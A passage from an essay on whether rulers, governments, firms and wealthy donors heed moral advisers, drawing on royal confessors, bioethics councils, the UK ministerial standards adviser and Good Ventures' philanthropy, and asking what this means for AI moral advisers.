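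This is a good argument in the case of a shopkeeper who wonders whether he may open on a minor feast day, because it protects him from a domineering priest and hardly anyone suffers if he is wrong. It is much weaker for a king deciding on a war, because other people suffer for his mistake. The Church partly accepted this distinction. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions, including the claim that a judge may decide a case on the less probable opinion, but he did not condemn probabilism itself.

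Something like probabilism could easily return with AI advisers. A leader could put a moral question to a dozen reputable systems, in several wordings, and cite the one that allowed what she planned. If the systems disagreed, she could say she had followed a defensible view. Under a stricter rule, if a mistake would harm other people, she would have to follow the view that seemed best supported.

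### Wei Zheng, and Machiavelli on flatterers

Wei Zheng, the most admired critic of a ruler in Chinese history, could not refuse his ruler absolution as a royal confessor could. He had served the elder brother of the future emperor Taizong and had advised him to move against Taizong. In 626 Taizong killed his brother, took the throne and gave Wei Zheng a post. For the next seventeen years Wei Zheng criticised the emperor's spending, appointments and military plans, apparently more than two hundred times. When he died in 643, Taizong said he had lost a mirror in which he could see his own faults. Taizong soon suspected his dead minister of disloyalty and had his memorial stone knocked down, but restored it after a failed invasion of Korea that he thought Wei Zheng would have prevented. Taizong seems to have listened partly because he remembered how the previous dynasty had collapsed, which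 made much of the advice useful to him as well as moral. He also cared a great deal about how historians would portray him, so the flattering stories deserve some caution.

Machiavelli's advice on flatterers, in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, is less concerned with morality. A prince can escape flattery only by letting people know that the truth won't offend him, but if everyone may speak freely, they will lose respect for him. He should therefore choose a few wise men and let only them tell him the truth, and only about what he asks. He should question them widely, then decide for himself. Machiavelli adds that a prince who isn't wise himself cannot be well advised, because good advice depends on the prince's good sense. A private AI adviser would remove the problem of lost respect, since nobody else would hear the criticism. But Machiavelli's prince wants the truth about his situation in order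 to keep his state, and an adviser who answers only his questions may never get to tell him that his goals are wrong.

### What the records leave out

These stories of exile and repentance probably give a misleading picture of how often kings listened. A dismissal produces letters, gossip and pamphlets, but a king who drops a plan after talking with his confessor may leave no trace. The seal of confession also prevented priests from recording what kings told them, although Bireley thinks their advice in confession was probably much the same as their advice elsewhere. Reinhardt (2004), reviewing Bireley's book, pointed out that writers often stress the influence of confessors in the Thirty Years War but seldom examine it closely. Vitelleschi sent Lamormaini nearly a thousand letters, but few of the replies survive.

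Suppose, with invented numbers, that confessors talk their kings out of thirty wrongful plans and lose their posts over three others. If records survive of every dismissal but only one success in ten, a historian will find three successes and three dismissals and conclude that kings listened half the time, when they actually listened in 30 cases out of 33, or about 91%.

But when confessors kept silent, that left no record either, and Caussin's fate must have made others more cautious. If confessors also noticed a hundred wrongful plans and said nothing for fear of losing their posts, then they changed only 30 plans out of 133, or about 23%. The same uncertainty applies to modern ethics advisers, whose dismissals make the news more often than their successes.

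### From the confessional to the AI adviser

An AI adviser can't threaten a ruler with anything comparable to hell. It could refuse to keep helping the ruler, as Ambrose refused to celebrate the Eucharist. But a king could nearly always find another priest, and an AI's refusal would matter only if the ruler couldn't get the same help from another system.

Replacing a confessor at least attracted attention. Richelieu could not change Caussin's moral views, so he had to send him to Brittany, and people were still arguing about the reasons long afterwards. A ruler who disliked his AI adviser's opinions could have its instructions rewritten overnight. The adviser would keep its name and manner, and perhaps only a few engineers would know about the change.

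When Richelieu chose Caussin as Louis XIII's confessor, he had only Caussin's book to go on, and he misread it. A ruler choosing an AI adviser could avoid this mistake by having his staff put a thousand moral questions to each candidate and reject any that objected to his plans.

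## What governments and firms did with ethics councils

Governments and companies that want moral advice often turn to an ethics council, a group of scholars, doctors, lawyers and sometimes clergy who usually publish their advice. This makes councils easier to study than royal confessors, because anyone can compare what the members recommended with what the leader did next. It also matters what the leader had said before asking. If a president has already announced a decision and the council then recommends it, the advice is confirming, even if every member was honest.

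Perhaps leaders heed councils when they have no settled view and resist them when they do. The table gives some of the best-known cases.

| Body and subject | Who appointed it | Who set the question | What the leader already wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock committee, embryos, 1984 | Ministers | Ministers | No agreed position | Parliament enacted most of it in 1990 |
| Clinton's commission, cloning, 1997 | President | President | Had already barred federal funds | He proposed the recommended ban; Congress did not pass it |
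| Clinton's commission, stem cells, 1999 | President | President | Had announced his policy | He declined part of the advice |
| Bush's council, cloning, 2002 | President | President and council | A ban on all human cloning | He kept asking for a complete ban |
| French committee, fertility treatment, 2017 | President, ministers and other institutions | The committee | Wider access | Parliament widened access in 2021 |
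| US fetal-tissue board, 2020 | Health secretary | Health secretary | Tighter limits | It advised refusing 13 of 14 projects |
| Alex Allan, bullying, 2020 | Prime minister | Prime minister | To keep his home secretary | He rejected the finding |
| German council, vaccine mandate, 2021 | President of parliament | Federal and state governments | A mandate | The council agreed; parliament refused |
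| Axon's board, face recognition, 2019 | Company | Company and board | No firm plan | The company held back |
| Axon's board, Taser drones, 2022 | Company | Company | To develop them | He announced them anyway, then paused |

People argued about most of these cases at the time. The table probably leaves out a lot of duller advice that officials quietly adopted.

### Asking after the decision

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton gave his National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to consider human cloning, but within two weeks he had barred federal money for it and asked private companies to hold off. In June the commission recommended a temporary legal ban on cloning to produce a child, mainly because it was unsafe, and Clinton sent Congress a bill for a five-year ban. The commission helped him turn his request to private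 companies into a proposed law, but he had already decided on his own to oppose human cloning.

Clinton also had a view on embryo research before the commission existed. In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, recommended allowing federal money for creating embryos for research in some cases. In *Statement on Federal Funding of Research on Human Embryos*, Clinton thanked the committees involved but refused to allow this funding. He also announced plans for a national bioethics commission to give further advice on such questions.

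In November 1998 Clinton asked the new commission about stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue and which scientists had just obtained from human embryos. On 14 July 1999, before the commission had reported, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1999) announced that the 1994 ban would stay and that "no other legal actions are necessary", because private companies could supply the cells. Two months later the commission delivered *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (1999), which recommended that federal money should also pay for taking cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment, a process that destroys the embryos. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1999), Clinton praised the members' thoroughness but did not commit to any of their recommendations. A White House letter that December described the value of the research in almost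 the same words as the July statement.

Clinton may have had practical reasons for this. Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and he would have had to persuade a Republican Congress to relax the ban. The Progress Educational Trust's *Embryonic stem cell controversy continues in US* reported that the White House had sided with the NIH's more cautious approach. The members also agreed with him that federal money should not pay for creating embryos for research, so he accepted that part of their advice and rejected the part that would have meant a fight with Congress.

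George W. Bush announced his own council in August 2001, in the speech announcing his stem-cell policy. In April 2002 he called for a ban on all human cloning, including cloning embryos for research. Three months later the council, led by the ethicist Leon Kass, unanimously opposed cloning children but split 10 to 7 on cloning embryos for research. The majority wanted a four-year moratorium, and the minority wanted to allow the research under regulation. Bush kept asking Congress for a complete ban, but Congress passed neither a ban nor a moratorium.

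Leaders elsewhere have also sought ethical advice after taking a position. In late November 2021 Olaf Scholz, the incoming German chancellor, backed compulsory Covid vaccination for adults. Days later the federal and state governments asked the German Ethics Council for its view, and by 22 December a large majority of its members supported extending compulsory vaccination, though some only for people at high risk. The council was not simply deferring to Scholz, since the president of parliament appoints its members and it can choose its own subjects. But in April 2022 the Bundestag rejected even compulsory vaccination limited to people over 60, by 378 votes to 296.

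In France, Emmanuel Macron said during his 2017 campaign that he favoured opening fertility treatment to single women and female couples. The national ethics committee approved the idea that June, and parliament made it law in 2021. The committee had also supported letting a widow use embryos that she and her husband had created before he died. The government disagreed, and the 2021 law kept the ban on this practice.

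### Advice that seems to have changed something

The strongest case is Britain's Warnock committee. The world's first test-tube baby was born in England in 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed the committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to decide what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended creating a licensing authority and permitting research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, though three members opposed all embryo research.

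MPs at first seemed opposed to embryo research, voting 238 to 66 in 1985 for a bill that would have stopped it, but the bill ran out of time. The government consulted the public, then drafted two versions of the clause on research, one permitting it and one forbidding it, and let MPs vote as they wished. In 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to permit research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the licensing authority and adopted the 14-day limit.

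The committee deserves only part of the credit, because scientists and patients had campaigned for research in the years between the votes, and the 1987 election had replaced some MPs. But its proposal gave the campaigners a definite rule to defend. It also mattered that the government had no agreed position on embryo research, so ministers could accept the result without admitting they had been wrong.

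French president François Hollande may have given up a policy because an ethics committee opposed it. In 2012 he campaigned on a promise that people with incurable illnesses could ask for medical help to end their lives in dignity. In 2013 a majority of France's ethics committee opposed legalising assisted suicide or euthanasia, and the law that parliament passed in 2016 allowed only deep sedation until death. But Hollande's promise was vague enough to cover sedation, and many doctors also opposed going further. In 2022 the committee, with different members, decided that assisted dying could be ethical under strict conditions, so a president who dislikes a council's answer can sometimes wait for a different one.

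### Choosing the members

Bush's council was divided at first, as its 10 to 7 vote shows. In February 2004 the White House dropped two members who had favoured allowing embryo research, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. It appointed three new members, whom critics considered closer to the president's views. Kass denied that the changes were political and said the council was moving on to other subjects.

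Barack Obama closed the President's Council on Bioethics in 2009 and set up a commission to give more practical advice. Its first report, on synthetic biology, recommended vigilance but no moratorium, so it required little of him. The commission closed in January 2017, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed a successor. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) describes a similar gap in the 1980s, when there was little public bioethics activity and Americans were sharply divided on several ethical issues.

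A government can also get the outcome it wants by not appointing an ethics board. From 1975, US rules required an ethics board to review any federally funded research on in vitro fertilisation. The board found in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but its charter lapsed in 1980 and no health secretary appointed another. Nobody could then give the required approval, so the government funded none of this research until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993.

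Congress also made it harder for health secretaries to refuse research on ethical grounds. The NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020) explains that a secretary can generally withhold funding on these grounds only if a majority of an ethics board advises it. If the majority advises funding the research, the secretary can refuse only by finding that advice arbitrary and capricious. But the law lets the secretary choose the board's members, so a secretary who wants to refuse can do so by appointing people who agree.

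In 2020 Trump's health secretary, Alex Azar, appointed all 15 members of a board to review research using tissue from aborted fetuses. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) shows that the administration had already ended such research in government laboratories the year before. The board advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals. Two members wrote in dissent that "a large majority" of the board had publicly opposed any such research, and that the board was meant to block as much funding as possible. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, joined nearly 70 organisations in a letter that called the result "a pre-determined objective".

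Judging by the votes, the membership seems to explain much of the result but not all of it. One proposal failed by 8 to 7 and three by 10 to 5, so if three members who voted to refuse had voted the other way, at most four of the thirteen refusals would have been reversed. Two refusals were unanimous, so the dissenters must have supported them too. In one of those cases the researchers had not supplied consent documents for all their sources of tissue. But some applicants had used fetal tissue as a comparison because an NIH call for proposals required it, and some members still held this against them.

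Biden's NIH stopped convening the board in April 2021 (Heidt, *NIH Reverses Limits on Human Fetal Tissue Research*). In January 2026 the second Trump administration ended all funding for human fetal tissue research. The health department's announcement quotes Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. saying that "the ethics demand it", but does not mention an ethics board.

A president's choice of ethics advisers who share his views can reasonably be defended. Nobody can certify experts on the moral status of a fetus as they can certify surgeons. Voters who elected a president opposed to abortion could reasonably object if he handed the question to professors who disagreed with him. By the same reasoning, a president elected to fund fetal tissue research could choose members who favoured it. According to the National Catholic Register's *Pro-Lifers Hail HHS Ethics Board's Findings Against Fetal Tissue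 Research*, supporters thought ethical review of these projects was long overdue.

This defence seems right about who should decide, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the advice, because a board chosen for its agreement gives a secretary very little evidence that he is right. If he wants to carry out his voters' wishes, he can do so openly without a board. The defence also does not help a dictator, and it only partly covers decisions whose main victims cannot vote.

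A company's employees may object to the people it appoints to an ethics council. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council on the ethics of its AI. It included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of employees signed a petition against her because of her views on transgender people and immigration, while others thought a council on AI should include conservatives. Google dissolved the council after about a week, before its first meeting.

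### Advisers who can resign

Britain's prime minister has an independent adviser on whether ministers have broken the Ministerial Code, the government's rules of conduct. The adviser can find fault with the prime minister or close allies. In 2020 the adviser, Sir Alex Allan, found that the home secretary, Priti Patel, had broken the code through behaviour towards civil servants that amounted to bullying, even if it was unintentional. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, decided that she had not broken the code and kept her in office. Allan resigned the same day.

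His successor, Lord Geidt, investigated who had paid to redecorate Johnson's flat and found that Johnson had acted unwisely but had not broken the code. Geidt later learned of messages between Johnson and the donor that nobody had shown him during the investigation. In June 2022 he resigned as well, saying that the government had asked him to advise on a plan that risked a deliberate breach of the code. Johnson left office without replacing him. Liz Truss, campaigning to succeed Johnson, suggested that what mattered was knowing right from wrong and that she had always acted with integrity, a belief that gives a leader little reason to consult an adviser.

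Sir Laurie Magnus has been the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards since December 2022, and in November 2024 Keir Starmer allowed him to open investigations without the prime minister's consent. Magnus told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee in January 2026 that he had not yet used this power but that it made ministers take him more seriously (*The Work of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards*, 2026). His advice is still not binding. He also told the committee that if a prime minister decided not to have an adviser, that would be a matter for Parliament.

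The annual report of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) lists four occasions on which the adviser, Magnus, gave Starmer written advice in the year to March 2026. Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, asked Magnus to look into her tax affairs and resigned on the day he reported. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, apologised for letting her family home without the required licence and stayed in office. Starmer expressed regret for approving an appointment after agreeing to keep out of related decisions. In the fourth case, Magnus found no breach by Josh Simons, a junior minister, but suggested that Starmer consider whether he still had confidence in Simons. Simons resigned (Henrys, *Cabinet Office minister Josh Simons resigns over Labour Together 'distraction'*).

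This is a much better record than Johnson's, and losing a deputy hurts a prime minister. But Magnus told the MPs that both prime ministers he had served understood the culture of standards, so his experience is little evidence of how one who doesn't would act. The comparison with Johnson is also weaker than it seems because Magnus's findings are public. Rejecting one would have embarrassed Starmer, so he could have acted on them even if he privately disagreed.

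The adviser also judges only whether individual ministers have behaved properly. He told the MPs that he can't hold the government to account for its collective decisions. He could, for example, tell a housing minister that she should have declared her shares in a property company, but not that her bill wrongs tenants. He needs evidence before he investigates. In June 2026 he declined to look into whether Starmer had deleted official messages, saying that an allegation needed some facts behind it "and not supposition alone", according to Nation.Cymru's *PM's ethics tsar rules out investigation into Starmer's disappearing WhatsApps*.

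In March 2026, after a scandal over his ambassador to Washington, Peter Mandelson, Starmer asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission to review the lobbying rules. Andy Burnham replaced him in July. That October, the commission's *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* urged the government to speed up reform, including changes to the lobbying rules.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off. The technology was still inaccurate and the company had no firm plan to sell it, so it gave up little by following the advice. In late 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada.

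In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to protect schools. The murders had probably moved Smith, and he may have thought the board was too cautious. Axon paused the project only after public criticism and after nine of the 12 board members said they would resign, so publicity seems to have influenced the company more than the vote did.

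Allan, Geidt and the Axon board could all make a leader's refusal known by leaving, which a private AI adviser could hardly do.

### How often do leaders take the advice?

RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003) traced how presidents, Congress, agencies, professional societies and other countries responded to the 120 recommendations in the six reports by Clinton's commission. The National Academies cite it and an earlier assessment of their own as documenting that such commissions influenced agency guidelines, professional policies, and state and federal law. A report that a president ignores may therefore still influence a hospital or a foreign parliament.

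Counting adopted recommendations would also overstate how often advice changes what anyone does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government adopts 60 of a council's 120 recommendations, but would have done 45 of those things anyway. It has adopted half of the advice, but the council made a difference in only 15 of the 75 cases (20%) where the government would otherwise have done something else.

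The most revealing cases are therefore the seven or more in which advisers told a leader something unwelcome. Clinton declined to seek funding for taking cells from leftover embryos, George W. Bush kept asking for a complete cloning ban, Macron's government refused to let widows use their embryos, and Johnson kept Patel in office. In 1989 the first President Bush's health secretary extended a ban on funding fetal-tissue transplants, although most of an expert panel had found the research acceptable. Only Hollande and Axon ended up close to their advisers' position, and Axon did so under public pressure. Seven hand-picked cases can't reliably show how often leaders heed unwelcome advice, but they fit the hypothesis that leaders resist councils when their minds are made up.

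The other half of the hypothesis, that leaders heed advice on questions they have not settled, has less support. Warnock's committee and Axon's first recommendation are the clearest examples, but neither required the leaders to give up very much, which may be why they followed the advice. It is also easy to assume afterwards that a leader who followed advice had an open mind. A fair test would record what leaders say about a question before a council reports, then compare how often those with and without a settled view follow advice that requires both groups to give up equally much.

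If the hypothesis is right, moral advisers will have the most influence on new questions, such as what people owe artificial minds, because few leaders have taken a public position on them yet. That influence would shrink as leaders made promises and companies came to depend on a particular answer. Warnock's committee started work four years after the first test-tube baby, before any fertility industry had much to lose.

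## Rich donors who asked to be corrected

A few very rich people have paid for advice that could change what they do with their money. They are probably the best evidence that powerful people sometimes want moral correction, because no church or voters made them ask for it.

The best-documented case is that of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. In 2010, when both were in their mid-twenties, they joined the Giving Pledge, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett's campaign to get billionaires to promise to give away most of their wealth. By 2014, Forbes put Moskovitz's fortune at $8.1 billion (Cha 2014, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*).

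### How they found their advisers

In 2011 Tuna left her job to work full-time on the couple's giving through their foundation, Good Ventures. Most people she asked told her to pick a cause she already believed in or one that affected her personally. Sergey Brin of Google, for example, had given $150 million towards research on Parkinson's disease, for which he has a genetic risk. Tuna thought donors who only follow their passions miss chances to do more good elsewhere, and she wanted to do the most good she could, whatever the area.

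This is close to de dicto moral motivation, though it didn't depend on believing ethics has a single right answer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* quotes Tuna saying "we don't think there is an objectively best cause".

In *The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's moral case for giving, Tuna read about GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few. Around the same time she met Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell after struggling to decide where to give $5,000 of his own. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna call an early conversation with him a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability, and that adding iodine to salt easily prevents it. They wondered how many other problems like this there were.

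Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, as Tuna announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, Good Ventures gave $500,000 to GiveWell's first choice of charity, which fights malaria, and $250,000 to its second, which fights a parasitic disease. GiveWell and Good Ventures then began working together to compare whole causes as well as charities. Tuna's list of possible causes grew to hundreds. For each, researchers asked how many people the problem affected and how badly, whether anyone could solve it, and how many others were already trying. The team removed asteroid strikes from the list after learning that NASA already tracks the large asteroids.

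This project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give over $4 billion. The money has gone to causes such as malaria vaccine trials, farm animal welfare and AI safety. Except perhaps for AI safety, these causes had no obvious connection to the couple's own lives.

The couple clearly consulted their advisers, and Karnofsky told Cha that Tuna was often frustrated by people who were prone to flattery. It is less clear that they heeded the advice in these early years, because they had few settled plans to give up. Tuna told Cha that, unlike most philanthropists, she had no fixed worldview and was starting with "a blank slate". The couple had already decided to give away most of their money, so the advisers only had to tell them where it should go.

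### What works and who counts

Most of the corrections on record concern facts. A donor who learns that NASA is already dealing with the risk from asteroids, or that iodised salt is cheap, can change her plans completely without changing her values. The same is true of her advisers. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for GiveWell partly because it had re-estimated how much good GiveWell's recommendations do per dollar. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI as one of the three. Assessing those risks is mainly a matter of predicting what will happen, although how much to spend on them also depends on how much future people matter.

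Corrections about whose interests matter morally are harder to find. Farm animals are the most likely example. Coefficient Giving estimates that its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion of them, largely by getting companies to promise better conditions. Cha's 2014 profile of the couple doesn't mention animals, though US policy, one of the broad areas it lists, could have included them.

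Moskovitz and Tuna's advisers may have persuaded them that chickens matter, or the two may have already thought so and learned only that campaigns against companies can help enormous numbers of chickens. Their letter supports the second explanation, since it describes them as driven from the start by "radical empathy" for all people and animals. But they wrote it 14 years after founding Good Ventures, and people who change their values may later remember having held the new ones all along.

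### What the foundation stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 the couple stopped following some of their advisers' recommendations. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not expand into new ones for now. It explained that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with them all. The foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it accepted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded.

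The foundation did not list the causes, but a commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement, *An update from Good Ventures*, named the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as insects and farmed shrimp, digital minds, and gene editing. A contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities confirmed in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that the foundation had withdrawn from farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, but the foundation declined to fund the work. Total spending on farm animals did not fall.

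So the foundation kept funding work on chickens and dropped insects. It dropped or declined most of the causes for which its advisers were asking the couple to care about a new kind of being, which makes this the most useful part of the story for understanding moral correction.

Moskovitz explained himself at length in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*. He said he had thought about the question of insects for a long time and could perhaps be convinced, but hadn't been yet. He had gone along with recommendations like this anyway: "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much." He was heeding his advisers, since he spent money and energy on things he doubted. But he did so because he trusted them, and by 2024 he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to continue deferring.

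Moskovitz said he saw digital minds as within the circle of moral concern, so his advisers did not need to convince him that digital minds matter morally. He thought the work was valuable and not very expensive, and he hoped another donor would pay for it. He declined to fund it himself because he was fully occupied with AI safety and because each new cause required attention, stress and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". In terms of the four links, the advice on insects failed to persuade him, while the advice on digital minds persuaded him but did not lead him to act.

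As an example of these burdens, Moskovitz describes a 2019 grant from the foundation to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin, though he hadn't voted for him, and a public clarification helped only a little. He had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants, but his team told him, correctly he thought, that critics would still hold him responsible. An AI adviser could do much of the reading and checking that exhausted him, but critics would still blame him for the grants.

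Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and apparently could no longer get grants, objected that the foundation was in effect blacklisting certain methods, associations and conclusions. He thought this would discourage people from following arguments to unpopular conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried narrower cuts, which hadn't worked. Other commenters defended him, saying donors should wholeheartedly believe in what they fund. This seems a fair defence of a private donor, as long as other donors believe in the work. The Navigation Fund took over funding Rethink Priorities' insect research until 2026, but nobody could step in like this if one person controlled nearly all the money.

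The client also put pressure on the adviser. Open Philanthropy announced that it would set a higher bar for recommending grants that might use up the foundation's limited attention. This is a mild version of the problem with Prendergast's yes men, since an adviser who knows what the client will refuse stops suggesting it. Hoffman had already argued in *GiveWell* that the ties between GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures created substantial conflicts of interest, and that GiveWell should recommend what it believed in rather than try to take the foundation's perspective. GiveWell limits the problem by capping support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). Open Philanthropy relied on Good Ventures far more heavily but, to its credit, still said publicly that it would have liked to explore digital minds, and invited other donors to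 get in touch.

In October 2025 the foundation became willing to consider grants on digital minds again. Nobody has said publicly whether a new argument, more money or more time led to the change.

### How unusual these donors are

Coefficient Giving reports that the vast majority of giving goes to areas donors choose because of their passions or experience. It also reports that only about one in four of the richest American billionaires has given away as much as 5% of their fortune. Many who have expressed an intention to give, it adds, are not on track to do so. Signing a pledge is therefore weak evidence of what a billionaire will do.

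In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion. If that earns 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion annually without getting poorer, so they give about 6% of what they could.

That figure may understate how much they will eventually give. By the end of 2014 Moskovitz and Tuna had made grants of nearly $45 million over three years, or about $15 million a year. A 5% return on their $8.1 billion would be $405 million, so they were giving away less than 4% of that return, and by this measure they looked stingier than the average billionaire. They were still deciding what to fund, and some of today's non-givers may be too. But if many were, older billionaires would probably have given away more than they have.

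Coefficient Giving says that donors often say they give little because they aren't confident they can find outstanding opportunities. If that is the real reason, better advice would lead them to give a lot more. But Coefficient Giving exists to supply that advice and hears mainly from people interested in it. Rich people may also say they don't know where to give because it is more comfortable than saying they don't want to give more.

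Demand for Open Philanthropy's advice is growing from a low base. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2025 that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health causes that Open Philanthropy recommended. That is about $150 million a year, or 0.3% of the $50 billion. Other advisers exist, so the share of giving that follows advice on which cause to choose must be higher. Still, most of the documented demand is for help with saving lives, and few donors need to be persuaded that this is a worthwhile goal.

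One donor who had been looking into environmental toxins decided independently to focus on lead poisoning, then suggested that Open Philanthropy start a joint fund. Twelve partners eventually committed over $125 million. The donor compared problems carefully and acted on the result, but mostly used Open Philanthropy to carry out a decision they had already made.

### Would enormous wealth make people generous?

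People who decide how society goes after transformative AI may be millions of times richer than anyone reading this. Moorhouse and MacAskill set out an argument that such people would spend most of their wealth on moral ends, even if they care about morality only a little, because spending more on themselves would soon bring them little benefit. A second house adds less to life than the first, and a twentieth adds almost nothing, but saving a thousandth child from malaria matters as much as saving the first.

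A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a woman spends *c* million dollars a year on herself and gives away *g* million, and her satisfaction is

ln(*c*) + 0.01 × *g*

The logarithm means that each doubling of her personal spending pleases her equally, so an extra million adds about 1/*c*. An extra million given away always adds 0.01. When she spends $10 million on herself, spending another million adds about 0.1, ten times as much as giving it away. The two are equal at $100 million, so she keeps everything up to that point and gives away the rest. If her moral preference were ten times weaker (0.001), she would start giving at $1 billion.

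| Yearly income | Share given, preference of 0.01 | Share given, preference of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0% | 0% |
| $200 million | 50% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 90% | 0% |
| $10 billion | 99% | 90% |
| $1 trillion | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A weaker preference for helping others delays someone's generosity but hardly changes how much they eventually give. If this is right, a dictator with even a slight concern for others would eventually devote nearly everything to them.

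The conclusion depends on morality being the only thing she wants without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some selfish wants may have no ceiling either. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want more and more shrines to himself, or always want larger works of art than a rival has. Suppose the woman also likes monuments to herself, and each million spent on them adds 0.02. She now spends $50 million on ordinary comforts and the rest on monuments, and she gives nothing even with an income of a trillion dollars. When two wants are both unlimited, all the extra money goes to the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger.

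The satisfaction of giving may also diminish as people give more. Suppose a donor gains equal satisfaction each time she doubles her giving, and likewise each time she doubles her own spending, but she puts 6% of the weight on giving and 94% on herself. She would then give 6% of her income whether she had a million dollars or a trillion. This formula fits present behaviour better, since Moorhouse and MacAskill find very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give. But present billionaires also keep much of their wealth invested in companies they want to control, so we can't tell from the 6% figure which formula describes them.

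Future technology would probably make selfish spending more tempting. Billionaires already give away only a small part of their income, even though nobody today can buy extra centuries of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that abundance will probably raise the share of resources spent altruistically, but they don't think it is a strong reason to expect most resources to be spent that way.

Even if it did, the money could serve a mistaken ideal. A ruler who wants his religion to fill the galaxy may want this without limit and have no interest in whether the religion is true. He would spend 99.99% of his fortune on what he believes is good, and abundance would have made his mistake much larger. Abundance does make correction easier to accept, because a trillionaire can fund research on insects without giving up any comfort. But Moskovitz could already afford this, and he ran out of patience,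 attention and political goodwill. More money buys little of these, and political goodwill depends on what other people think of him.

### How far the cases generalise

Moskovitz and Tuna are well known as donors partly because they asked for advice and wrote about it. Their example shows that such donors exist, but it is almost no evidence of how common they are. Such donors could also be undercounted, since a billionaire who quietly drops a pet project after talking to a philosopher leaves no record. But most giving follows donors' own passions, so there probably aren't very many of these hidden cases.

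It was also unusually easy for them to take advice. Tuna began before she had a public position on any cause, and nobody had elected her to hold one. Neither of them was likely to lose a job or power by changing their mind about a cause such as malaria. They asked their advisers how to use wealth they had already decided to give away. Their history doesn't show how they would have responded to advice to give up something they meant to keep. A head of state who asked an honest AI adviser about his aims might get that kind of advice, such as to give up territory or hold an election he could lose.

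A ruler would therefore resemble Moskovitz in 2024 more than Tuna in 2011. He would already have firm convictions and enemies ready to blame him for anything strange his adviser recommended. Moskovitz cared a great deal about doing good and had spent more than a decade with advisers he had helped set up, but he still declined to follow their advice on insects.

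## Could a more persuasive adviser win over a reluctant listener?

Moskovitz said he could perhaps be convinced that insects matter morally, but nobody had managed it. An optimist might blame the people who tried. Most people have met unfamiliar moral views only in leaflets or from friends, neither of which could answer their particular objections. An AI moral adviser could answer those objections and any that followed. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists further advantages: an AI system can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, it doesn't get tired, and it has no reputation to protect. If people resist moral arguments mainly because they hear bad ones, a leader who never wanted correction might still accept it from an adviser who argued well enough.

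### Conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a more persuasive adviser could win over a reluctant listener comes from research on conspiracy theories. Influential accounts held that these beliefs satisfy psychological needs, so evidence against them would have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the evidence believers had been shown was not compelling enough, or not tailored well enough to each person. About 2,000 believers discussed either their theory or an unrelated subject with GPT-4 Turbo. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, so a person who was 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. The effect was still there two months later.

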